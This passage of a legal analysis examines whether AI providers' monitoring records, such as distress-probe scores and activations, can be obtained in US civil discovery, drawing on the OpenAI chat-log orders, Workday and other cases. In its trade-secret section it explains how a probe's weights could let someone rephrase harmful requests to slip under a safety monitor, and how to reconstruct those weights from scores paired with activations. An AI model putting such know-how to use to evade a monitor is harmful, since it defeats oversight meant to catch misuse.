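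Users may not be bound by terms that are hard to notice. In August 2026 a judge kept a privacy class action against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in California. Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms that would have moved the case to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling was about where to hold the lawsuit, but a similar lack of notice could weaken a claim that users consented to monitoring. Even users who saw a notice that the company may review chats could argue that it did not mention distress scores.

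## Can an opponent in an American lawsuit obtain them?

An opponent can probably obtain stored internal-state records from the conversation that a US lawsuit is about, if they are relevant to a claim or defence. Records from millions of other users are harder to get, although a federal court has ordered OpenAI to hand over chat logs on that scale. The federal discovery rules described here are settled law, but how they apply to these records is an inference. State courts have their own rules, many of which resemble the federal ones.

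Suppose the clinic is in the United States and its assistant told the patient that it was fine to stop taking sertraline. The patient stopped abruptly, fell ill, and sued the clinic and the provider for negligence in federal court. The patient's lawyers already have the conversation, but they want to know whether the monitoring system detected distress at 09:14 and nobody responded.

### Relevance and proportionality

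Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. In a 2025 discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, an employment case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California put the initial burden of showing relevance and proportionality on the party seeking the material.

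Relevance depends on what the parties dispute. The distress score is relevant if the patient alleges that the clinic ignored a warning, because the score could show that a warning existed. In a copyright suit against the same provider, the score would be irrelevant to whether the model copied anything.

For proportionality, judges weigh six factors. The table applies them to a modest request and a very large one.

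| Factor | The patient's own scores and flag | One layer of activations from a day of all customers' traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | Patient safety | Patient safety |
| Amount in controversy | One person's injury | One person's injury |
| Access to the information | Only the defendants have it | Only the provider has it |
| The parties' resources | The provider can easily afford a search | The patient could hardly afford to analyse the result |
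| Importance for resolving the case | Shows what the system detected | Nearly all of it concerns other people |
| Burden against likely benefit | One query and a few kilobytes | Some 33 TB, and a million private conversations |

Rule 34, which governs the request, covers electronically stored information, including "data compilations", in any medium from which someone can obtain information. A table of probe scores or features is a data compilation on almost any reading. Raw activations should qualify too, because the rule extends to information that the responding party must first translate "into a reasonably usable form". If the provider deleted the text of a conversation but kept a full layer of its activations, the patient could ask the provider under this clause to run the search that recovers the words.

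### The order for 20 million chat logs

The closest precedent is the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case is now being heard together with those of other publishers and authors in a federal court in New York. The news organisations wanted users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs, and the dispute came to focus on a sample of 20 million, from which OpenAI was removing identifying details.

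In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with each other's material, did not protect its users. Wang also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case brought by music publishers, in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records.

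OpenAI had itself relied on an earlier ruling in the *Concord* case, which used Cochran's formula to decide how many conversations to sample:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the sample size, p is the expected share of conversations with the property being measured, e is the acceptable error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 reproduces an article, and the parties want to measure that share to within a tenth of its value. Then p is 0.0001, e is 0.00001, and n is about 3.8 million. Measuring rare events this precisely requires large samples, so a party measuring how often a rarely triggered probe goes off could have a statistical reason to ask for millions of scores.

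OpenAI sought reconsideration and lost in December. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the magistrate judge reasoned that even logs without any of the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. She found that reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them and placing them under a protective order was enough to protect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records that she also ordered the company to give the same logs to the authors bringing a class action, and that on 10 December she refused to pause the orders while OpenAI appealed to the district judge.

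That judge, Sidney Stein, affirmed both orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as writing that the magistrate judge had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance. A district judge overturns such an order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so another magistrate judge could have weighed privacy and relevance differently and also been upheld.

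On 9 March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce two further "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs and to agree with the plaintiffs on a method of de-identifying them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Unlike later logs, they could therefore show what the model did without the filter.

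In September 2025 the court refused OpenAI's request to compel the New York Times to produce records of the newspaper's own use of AI. The lawsuit is about what OpenAI copied and what ChatGPT reproduced, and a newspaper's internal use of AI tools is less relevant to either. A provider that wanted records of every AI tool the clinic's staff used could face the same difficulty.

By analogy, the patient might obtain de-identified distress scores from other conversations, including ones where nothing went wrong, to show how the clinic normally responded to flags. Users' privacy would not automatically prevent this. The provider also could not count on being allowed to produce only the rows it considered relevant.

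The analogy is weaker for raw activations because they are much harder to de-identify. OpenAI spent two and a half months removing personal details from the text of its 20 million logs. Deleting a patient's name from a transcript does not remove it from the activations computed from that transcript. To remove it, the provider would have to edit the text and run the model again, which would change the activation at every later token. It would then hand over activations that the model never computed for any user. For probe scores, deleting the account numbers and exact times may be enough.

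### Logs split between two companies

Rule 34 covers only what a party has in its "possession, custody, or control". In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday and some of its customers each said that the other should produce the records. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that one of Workday's tools rates an applicant's match with a job as strong, good, fair or low. These ratings are similar to probe scores because a vendor's software computes them about individuals for another organisation to use.

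The applicants asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to compel production, although the data were on Workday's own servers (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, 2026). The contract allowed Workday to disclose a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday control of the data, because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The contract also gave customers ownership of the data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the outcome almost entirely to such terms, including the storage of each customer's data in an isolated area.

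Some customers had meanwhile responded to subpoenas by telling the applicants to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this together. The applicants appealed to District Judge Rita Lin. She asked Workday to respond on the question of possession but left the ruling in place on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

If the clinic's contract resembled Workday's, and the distress scores stayed in the clinic's account, the patient should request them from the clinic. The provider could not use the *Workday* ruling to withhold a separate copy it kept to detect misuse, because it would possess that copy for its own purposes. If the patient had sued only one of them, the patient could subpoena the other under Rule 45, though courts give outsiders to a lawsuit more protection from burdensome demands.

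The location of the lawsuit also matters. Federal courts in California ask whether a party has a legal right to obtain the material, while federal courts in New York can order production from a party that has only the practical ability to get it. A clinic that could download its scores from the provider's monitoring dashboard would probably meet the New York test even if its contract did not mention the scores.

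### If the record exists

The patient first has to find out what the defendants stored. In May 2025 the applicants suing Workday asked for the demographic data it had used to test its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this and denied the request. Such answers can be wrong. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, Meta's corporate witnesses denied the existence of a researcher's logs of downloads from a pirate library, but Meta produced them in April 2025. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs learned of another internal database only through a hyperlink in a document.

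The patient's lawyers can question a company under oath through a representative, whom the company must prepare to answer on its behalf. In the March 2026 order against OpenAI, the court found that the company's representative was not properly prepared and that this had frustrated the questioning. The lawyers would also need to name all five kinds of record, because a request for "activations" could miss a table that the provider calls "safety classification scores".

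Once the patient has identified a record, the court's decision on whether to order its disclosure is likely to depend on how much it reveals about how the system works. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns an algorithm that allegedly overrode doctors' decisions about patients' care. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how the algorithm worked and why the company had developed it, but denied a request for the algorithm's data, rules and source code. The patient's distress score is a result about one person, so it should be easier to obtain than the probe's weights. Raw activations are also results about one person, but a provider can argue that they reveal something about the model.

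A provider may also exaggerate the burden by proposing an unnecessarily expensive way of producing the records. This happened in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, about a Michigan system that automatically accused benefit claimants of fraud. The state agency proposed to open each claimant's record screen by screen, print the pages and scan them. The defendants' lawyers replied that a single database query could export the same data. The court did not settle the technical question, but it refused to start from the most burdensome method just because the agency controlled the system. If the patient asks for one column of scores, a provider should not be able to object by citing the cost of recovering every layer.

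### If the record existed only in memory

*Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007) is the main authority for demanding data that a company never saved. Film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The operators had not turned on logging, but their servers kept visitors' IP addresses and the files they requested in working memory for about six hours. A magistrate judge in Los Angeles held that data in working memory are electronically stored information under Rule 34. She ordered the operators to start saving the data and produce them with the IP addresses masked.

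The operators objected that the magistrate judge was making them create new records, but she considered the data to exist already. A district judge upheld her order but stressed that it did not require websites in general to keep such data. The order was based on the importance of this particular information, the lack of another way to get it and the burden on these defendants. The decision does not bind other courts. The order covered only future data, since nobody could recover what the servers had already overwritten, and the magistrate judge declined to punish the operators for that loss.

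Like the TorrentSpy data, an activation exists briefly in a machine's memory. But it usually disappears much sooner, and saving every layer for every customer would cost far more than saving a list of IP addresses. An earlier New York case, *Convolve v. Compaq* (2004), is a better comparison for much of this material. Engineers had tuned a disk drive while watching readings on an oscilloscope, and each reading vanished when they made the next adjustment. The court refused to punish the company for failing to save the readings, because the company had never had a business reason to save them.

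A probe score that the software computes and discards is closer to *Bunnell*, because it is small and an engineer could probably log it with little effort. If the clinic's assistant were still in use and its safety were in dispute, a court could plausibly order the defendants to save distress scores from then on, though this would not recover the patient's score from 3 November. In 2025, a court issued a similar order requiring OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

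### If someone could recompute the record

If a provider has kept the conversation and the model, it can recompute the activations and run the old probe on them. The law is unsettled on whether a court can order the provider to do this.

The provider would rely on the settled principle that Rule 34 does not require a party to create documents. The patient could reply that courts regularly order companies to run new queries on a database and produce the results, as a federal court in California observed in *Apple v. Samsung* in 2013. Rule 34 also lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" stored information, which includes both the transcript and the model's weights. Running the transcript through the model is arguably a test of both.

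The provider can reasonably respond to the database comparison that a query retrieves or adds up stored values, whereas an activation is in neither the transcript nor the weights and is produced only when the model runs. The committee that added testing and sampling to the rule in 2006 also warned that the change did not create a routine right of direct access to an opponent's computer system. A judge would probably be more willing to order the provider to rerun one conversation than to order it to give the patient's expert the weights.

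The patient might not need a court order. If the assistant runs on an open model, an expert can download it and recompute the activations from the patient's own copy of the chat. The expert would still need the clinic's hidden instructions and the exact version of the model. If a defendant's expert recomputes activations and testifies about them, Rule 26(a)(2) generally requires that expert's report to disclose the data the expert considered.

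Even a provider that has kept the weights may be unable to recompute the activations, because an old model may need software or hardware that the provider no longer runs. Cen and colleagues expect developers to argue that running retired models is impossible or very expensive. A newer model can't be used instead, because its training will have arranged its internal numbers differently. The old probe would apply its weights to the wrong quantities and output a meaningless score. Recomputing the activations also requires all the text the model received, including any instructions or medical documents that the clinic's software inserted without showing them to the patient.

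Even with the right model and text, a software update, a new chip or a different number of simultaneous users can change the result. Each can alter the order in which the computer adds numbers, and that order affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but they do billions of additions.

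These differences are usually tiny, so a recomputed 0.62 would probably still exceed the clinic's threshold of 0.60, but a score of 0.6001 might not, and the flag would disappear. The differences can be larger in models divided into sub-networks, because a slight change in one number can send a token to a different sub-network. An expert could repeat the calculation on several machines and report the range of scores.

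A score can be hard to reproduce even with a court's help, as a case about Houston schoolteachers shows. The school district used a statistical model to rate teachers and dismissed some with low ratings. The teachers' expert received part of the source code under a protective order but still could not replicate the scores. Each teacher's rating depended on data about all the other teachers and their students. A probe score does not depend on other users' data, so it should be easier to recompute if the provider has kept the model, the probe and the full text.

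### How courts have treated requests to look inside software

Cen and colleagues count activations, weights and outputs as forms of access to a model. Their 2026 study reviews disputes over evidence about AI and older automated systems. It describes a vicious circle in which people cannot justify a request for evidence without information that only the company has, and the company need not provide that information until they justify the request. The researchers chose cases they already knew, cases from a textbook and news reports, and others linked to these by citation, so their collection illustrates the problem but cannot show how common it is.

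A more systematic part of the study covers all 24 proceedings in which the researchers found a dispute over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court considered published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies sufficient. A New Jersey court disagreed in *Pickett* (2021). It noted that the developer or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that an audit of a rival program's code had uncovered an error that validation studies had missed.

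A provider could use the reasoning in *Chubbs* to argue that its published system card describes the distress probe well enough. The patient could answer, as in *Pickett*, that the provider wrote the card and that a general description cannot reveal a fault in version 3.

The figure of 21 in 24 is a poor guide to the patient's chances of getting a score. The TrueAllele disputes all concerned one company's product and arose in criminal cases, which have different rules from civil discovery. Later courts also relied on earlier rulings, so the 21 refusals are not fully independent. Most importantly, the defendants already had the program's result and wanted its source code, which is much more like asking for the probe's weights than asking for the score.

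Some courts have ordered much fuller disclosure. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged a program that had cut their care budgets. They obtained the program's training data, the weight of each variable, and the inputs and outputs for each person. The program was a fairly simple statistical model built by the state, so the case is a weaker guide to disclosure for a commercial language model.

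### A proposed three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for such disputes, based on existing rules about relevance, necessity and proportionality. The test is a suggestion to judges and has no legal force of its own.

1. The judge compares what each side can already examine. The request fails if the person making it could prove the claim without further access, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
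2. The judge compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

   requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

3. The company may offer an alternative. This must be equally useful for proving the point and must not lower the ratio accepted in the previous step.

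"Benefit" here means what it would cost the person to get equivalent access independently. "Risk" combines how much the company could lose with how likely that loss is.

If the patient claims only that the assistant gave dangerous advice, the transcript may be enough to prove what it said, and a request for internal-state records would fail at the first step. A claim that the defendants ignored a detected warning needs more than the transcript, which does not show whether the probe detected anything. Stored scores and a flag would show this. Raw activations would help only if the scores were missing or the patient disputed them, and an expert could get a reliable reading from the activations.

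The baseline for the second step is a chance to send test messages to the same assistant and see which ones trigger its distress probe. The amounts are invented.

| Requested access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: test messages | $40,000 | $10,000 | 4 |
| Scores and flag from the patient's conversation | $30,000 | $2,000 | 15 |
| One layer of raw activations from the same conversation | $100,000 | $50,000 | 2 |

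The request for scores passes easily. The request for raw activations fails, although it has the largest benefit, because the provider fears a 5% chance of a leak that would cost it $1 million. The patient could instead ask only to examine the activations on the provider's premises. If that cut the chance of a leak to 1%, the risk would fall to $10,000, the ratio would rise to 10, and the request would pass.

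The result therefore depends heavily on a risk estimate that comes mainly from the provider. The measure of benefit is also questionable. Activations from a closed model score highly because they are extremely expensive to obtain independently, even if they would prove very little. Cen and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that nobody can know in advance how likely the evidence is to prove a claim. Only the first step therefore really checks whether activations would give the court useful information.

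Under the third step, the provider could offer to run probes chosen by the patient's expert on its own computers and hand over only the scores. The scores could be as useful as the activations if the expert could also check the software and repeat the tests. A result from only the provider's own probe would not be as useful, since the patient may want to show that this probe was faulty.

An expert who runs tests on an opponent's computers risks losing the results. OpenAI gave the New York Times's lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. In November 2024, after the newspaper's side had worked for more than 150 hours, the programs and search results on one machine were lost. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the machines had been used. The patient's expert would therefore want the right to keep an independent copy of every score.

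## Which objections can keep them from disclosure?

The usual objections probably won't stop the patient in the sertraline example from obtaining the distress score and flag from their own conversation. Objections are more likely to succeed against requests for other users' raw activations or the distress probe's weights, and they should usually protect tests that a company's lawyers ordered because of the lawsuit. Most of the rules below are settled law, but no court has applied them to internal-state records, so the conclusions about those records are inferences.

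### Other users' privacy

Privacy matters most when the patient asks for other people's records. OpenAI argued for withholding such records in December 2025, when it fought the order to produce 20 million chats. It said that the scale of the disclosure was "irreconcilable" with proportionality and that the magistrate judge had minimised privacy concerns she called sincere. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes another objection, that the users had no stake in the lawsuit and no chance to defend their information.

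Judge Stein rejected these arguments in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a securities case about wiretapped telephone calls, but ChatGPT's users, unlike the people on those calls, had "voluntarily submitted their communications", as the National Law Review reports. Stein agreed with the magistrate judge that the safeguards for the sample were sufficient, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*.

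The wiretap comparison fits some internal-state records better than others. A patient who types a question knows that somebody's computer receives the words, and a full layer of activations is those words in another form. But the patient never submitted a distress score and may not know that one exists. Piotr, the husband whose drinking a patient mentioned, submitted nothing. A court could reasonably give more weight to privacy in these last two cases.

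De-identification, one of the safeguards in the OpenAI case, mostly fails for raw activations because they still encode the names removed from the transcript. Disclosing the edited transcripts with the original activations could make the names easier to recover. An expert could use the unedited passages to train a network that predicts text from activations, then run it on the activations for the removed names. This would not require the language model's weights. Such networks have worked well on short passages in GPT-2, but how well they would work on a frontier model is unknown.

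The protective order would then be nearly the only safeguard. It could limit who opens the files, forbid attempts to recover text and require the lawyers to destroy their copies after the case. A judge can punish someone who breaks such an order but cannot undo a leak. Letting the expert examine the activations on the provider's premises would be safer, as would withholding them if the scores are enough to settle the question.

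### The Stored Communications Act

A provider might also argue that federal law forbids it to hand over users' messages. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Stored Communications Act (1986) generally bars providers of communication and remote computing services from disclosing the contents of communications. The Act has no exception for subpoenas in civil lawsuits. According to Justia, the California Supreme Court held in the criminal case *Facebook v. Superior Court* (2018) that defendants could not enforce subpoenas for messages that users had kept restricted. Providers may disclose messages with the user's consent, so the Act should not prevent the patient from obtaining their own records.

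Whether the Act covers chatbots is disputed. Salgado and Pell, two surveillance law experts quoted by Stanford CIS (2026), argue that a prompt to an AI service counts as the contents of a communication even though no second person receives it. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably applies to many chatbot providers.

If it does, it probably protects most internal-state records too. Federal law defines "contents" to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The label "antidepressant medication" easily fits that definition. A distress score probably does too, because it is information about what the patient meant. An entry showing only that account 40718 was active at 09:14 would not be contents, and the Act lets providers disclose such data to private parties.

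The provider's own monitoring could undermine this objection. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business. A provider that runs probes on messages to improve its products would be in much the same position. The EFF, a digital rights group, replied that the Act has always protected messages that a provider can read, and it urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists the case as pending there, and a search found no ruling.

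### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

In December 2026, a federal judge in California considered the Act in litigation over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. That case also began with a stored alert.

The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits allege that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for "gun violence activity and planning". The victims' law firm, Edelson (2026), says that a specialised safety team then reviewed the account and concluded that she posed a credible threat to real people. According to Michigan Public (2026), the complaint alleges that the team urged management to tell the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders chose only to deactivate the account. OpenAI explained that her activity had not met its internal threshold of an "imminent" threat, according to Boynton (2026), in *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler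 Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. She opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about this account until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI met provincial officials the next day, in a meeting arranged before the shooting, and did not mention its earlier concerns. It asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) the day after that meeting, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In the spring, chief executive Sam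 Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

On 29 April, Edelson filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco's federal district. The claims include negligence, wrongful death and product liability. More families sued later, as did British Columbia, which had hired lawyers over what its government called OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In September, OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to Canada, where most of the witnesses are (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). That autumn, *Mother Jones* published parts of the shooter's conversations.

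On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed in the court's files. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in access. She considered a "blanket" sealing request particularly inappropriate because the press had already revealed so much. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. During the month or more that the motions were pending, nobody from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

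At the plaintiffs' request, Corley allowed narrow redactions of material including advice on making explosives and other weapons. She would not redact sexual content, because ChatGPT's answers to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems were central to the case. She ordered the release of the remaining logs on 8 December and gave the parties 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for sealing the conversations about weapons.

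The order was about making the logs public. The plaintiffs evidently had them already, since they proposed the redactions. Lawyers exchange most discovery material privately, and a judge can keep it confidential for "good cause" under Rule 26(c). Once a party files the material with a motion about the merits of the case, California's federal courts usually apply a stricter test and require compelling reasons to keep it confidential. A provider that has to give a patient a score can therefore still try to keep it from the public.

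Judges usually decide what to seal document by document. In the copyright case against it, Meta (2025) asked to seal only limited passages, such as employees' email addresses and information it had promised third parties to keep confidential. An earlier ruling in that case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Seal*, sealed some exhibits in full, accepted redactions in two and refused to seal four others. A court taking the same approach might publish the patient's distress score but black out the patient's name and unrelated medical details. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge shooter, the patient is alive and can ask for these redactions.

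It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI's flag came from a probe or from a classifier that reads text, and the order concerned the conversations themselves. If a party ever filed raw activations, a redaction like Corley's would be harder. Blacking out bomb-making instructions in a transcript would achieve little if the activations for those words remained in the court file and the model's weights were public. Removing only those activations might not be enough, because later activations also depend on the missing words and a reader could use them to test guesses.

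### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Cen and colleagues recount that in the copyright cases, OpenAI's lawyers refused access to information about its models "on commercial grounds", and Meta said it withheld the composition of Llama 2's training data for competitive reasons. Federal courts do not give trade secrets absolute protection. Rule 26(c) lets a judge order that a secret be revealed only in a specified way, and two arrangements are common.

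- Under an **attorneys'-eyes-only** order, the patient's outside lawyers and approved experts may see the material, but the patient may not. The provider can usually object to an expert in advance, for instance because the expert advises a rival. This could be a serious obstacle in a field with few independent experts.
- In a **supervised inspection**, the expert works on a computer without internet access, often at the other side's offices. The expert may take notes but cannot copy files, and may print only a limited number of pages.

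The page limits that courts developed for source code would not protect a simple probe. A probe with 8,192 weights fits on 21 pages at 400 numbers a page.

A probe's weights are more sensitive than its scores because they apply to every conversation. Someone who had the weights and could read the model's activations could rephrase a harmful request until its score fell below the threshold. This is a good argument for restricting access to a cyberattack probe, but a much weaker one for the clinic's distress probe, which few people have reason to evade.

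A feature dictionary, the full list of a sparse autoencoder's features and their labels, could reveal which concepts a company has learned to detect, and it is expensive to make. A dictionary of a million features, each with 8,192 numbers, is about 16 GB at 2 bytes per number. But the feature record from the patient's question contains only a handful of the labels. A probe or dictionary also works only with the model it was trained on, so a rival without that model would gain less than the provider might suggest.

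One score reveals almost nothing about the weights, but many scores paired with activations can reveal them completely. Suppose activations consist of two numbers and the probe multiplies these by unknown weights w₁ and w₂. The activation (1, 2) scores 0.8 and the activation (2, 1) scores 0.7:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8

2w₁ + w₂ = 0.7

The only solution is w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.3. With 8,192 weights, an expert would need at least 8,192 such equations. Five conversations of 2,000 tokens each would supply 10,000 equations if the log holds an exact score for every token. The expert would first have to undo the function that converts scores to the range from 0 to 1. Rounded scores would give only an approximation, and more complicated probes would be harder to reconstruct. A provider therefore has reasonable grounds to refuse to produce raw activations and exact scores together in bulk, even though it could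 safely produce the patient's score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar separation in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could see his risk scores and the information behind them, but the company kept the calculation secret. The court held that this did not violate his right to a fair process, though it required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits. Cen and colleagues object that a person cannot tell from one score and its inputs whether the program treats people like them unfairly. The patient has the same problem. The score is enough to show that the system raised an alert, but to show that the probe was badly designed, an expert may need its weights or a chance to test it.

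Substitutes for disclosing secret material can also miss evidence. In the New York Times case, OpenAI is to search its own training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. The newspapers do not have to see the whole dataset, but the search can miss paraphrases and quotations of fewer than six words.

### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The work-product rule, Rule 26(b)(3), protects material that a party or its representative prepares because of a current or expected lawsuit.

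| Material | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| The distress score that the probe logged at 09:14 | None: the software would have logged it anyway |
| The engineers' monthly report on false alarms | None, even if a lawyer receives a copy |
| A lawyer's confidential memo on whether the clinic must telephone flagged patients | Attorney-client privilege |
| New scores from reruns that the provider's lawyer ordered after the patient complained | Work product |

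Work-product protection is strongest for "opinion" work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking and is almost never discoverable. An opponent can obtain "fact" work product by showing that it substantially needs the material and can't get the equivalent another way without undue hardship. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors' lawyers had tested whether ChatGPT could summarise their clients' books. The court treated the prompts as opinion work product because they reflected the lawyers' decisions about how to question the system. Another California judge followed this approach for prompts and outputs in *Concord v. Anthropic*, according to Inside Class Actions.

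The provider's reruns would have similar protection if its lawyer chose what to test. But if the provider no longer has the original score and its engineers just ran the patient's message through the old model once, the result would contain little legal thinking. If the model is closed, the patient cannot repeat the test, so a judge might order the provider to hand over the result. The provider would also lose protection for any test results it chose to rely on in court. In *Tremblay*, the loss covered only the material the plaintiffs had used in their complaint.

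Labeling routine logs "privileged" does not protect them from disclosure. In the litigation over social media addiction, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused Meta of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing, among other evidence, Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. A federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims for 300 documents again (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

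### What *Heppner* decided

*United States v. Heppner* (February 2026) concerned a user's own chats. Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, used Anthropic's Claude to work through possible defences after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The government found the conversations on his devices when it searched his home (Manatt's *Clicking “Ask AI” Can Nix Privilege, Court Warns*). Judge Jed Rakoff accepted that Heppner had included information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them (Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026)). He still ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. The chats were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and the platform's privacy terms meant that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. They were not protected work product because his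 lawyers had not directed the work and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

The decision is narrower than some commentary suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Rakoff applied ordinary privilege principles and did not hold that using AI always forfeits protection. The result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, or if he had used a business version with confidentiality terms. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman representing herself had used AI to prepare her case. He reasoned that programs like ChatGPT "are tools, not persons", so using one discloses nothing to an outsider (Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation* (2026)).

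Rakoff did not consider records that Anthropic might hold, let alone activations. If a user's chat is not privileged, a probe score computed from it is presumably not privileged either. More importantly for lawyers, if a law firm's prompts are opinion work product, a full layer of activations from those prompts should have the same protection, because somebody could recover the prompts from the activations. But the firm might never learn that its records were in a large sample of users' records, and the provider might not know which records came from lawyers.

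### The self-critical analysis privilege

A company may argue that it will stop looking for its own mistakes if opponents can read what it finds. A federal court in Washington, D.C., accepted this argument in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). A patient's estate had sued the hospital for malpractice and asked for the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed the patient's treatment. The court refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other's work frankly if their comments could reappear in a lawsuit. To get the minutes, the estate had to show exceptional necessity, and it had not. Some later courts extended the idea to other internal reviews under the name "self-critical analysis privilege".

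Most federal courts have declined to recognise the self-critical analysis privilege. Courts are reluctant to create new privileges because privileges keep relevant evidence out of litigation. In 1990, the Supreme Court refused a comparable privilege for universities' confidential tenure reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews conducted before an accident. The court reasoned that companies have other good reasons to continue such reviews, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. An AI provider similarly needs its probes to detect misuse, whether or not litigants can demand the scores.

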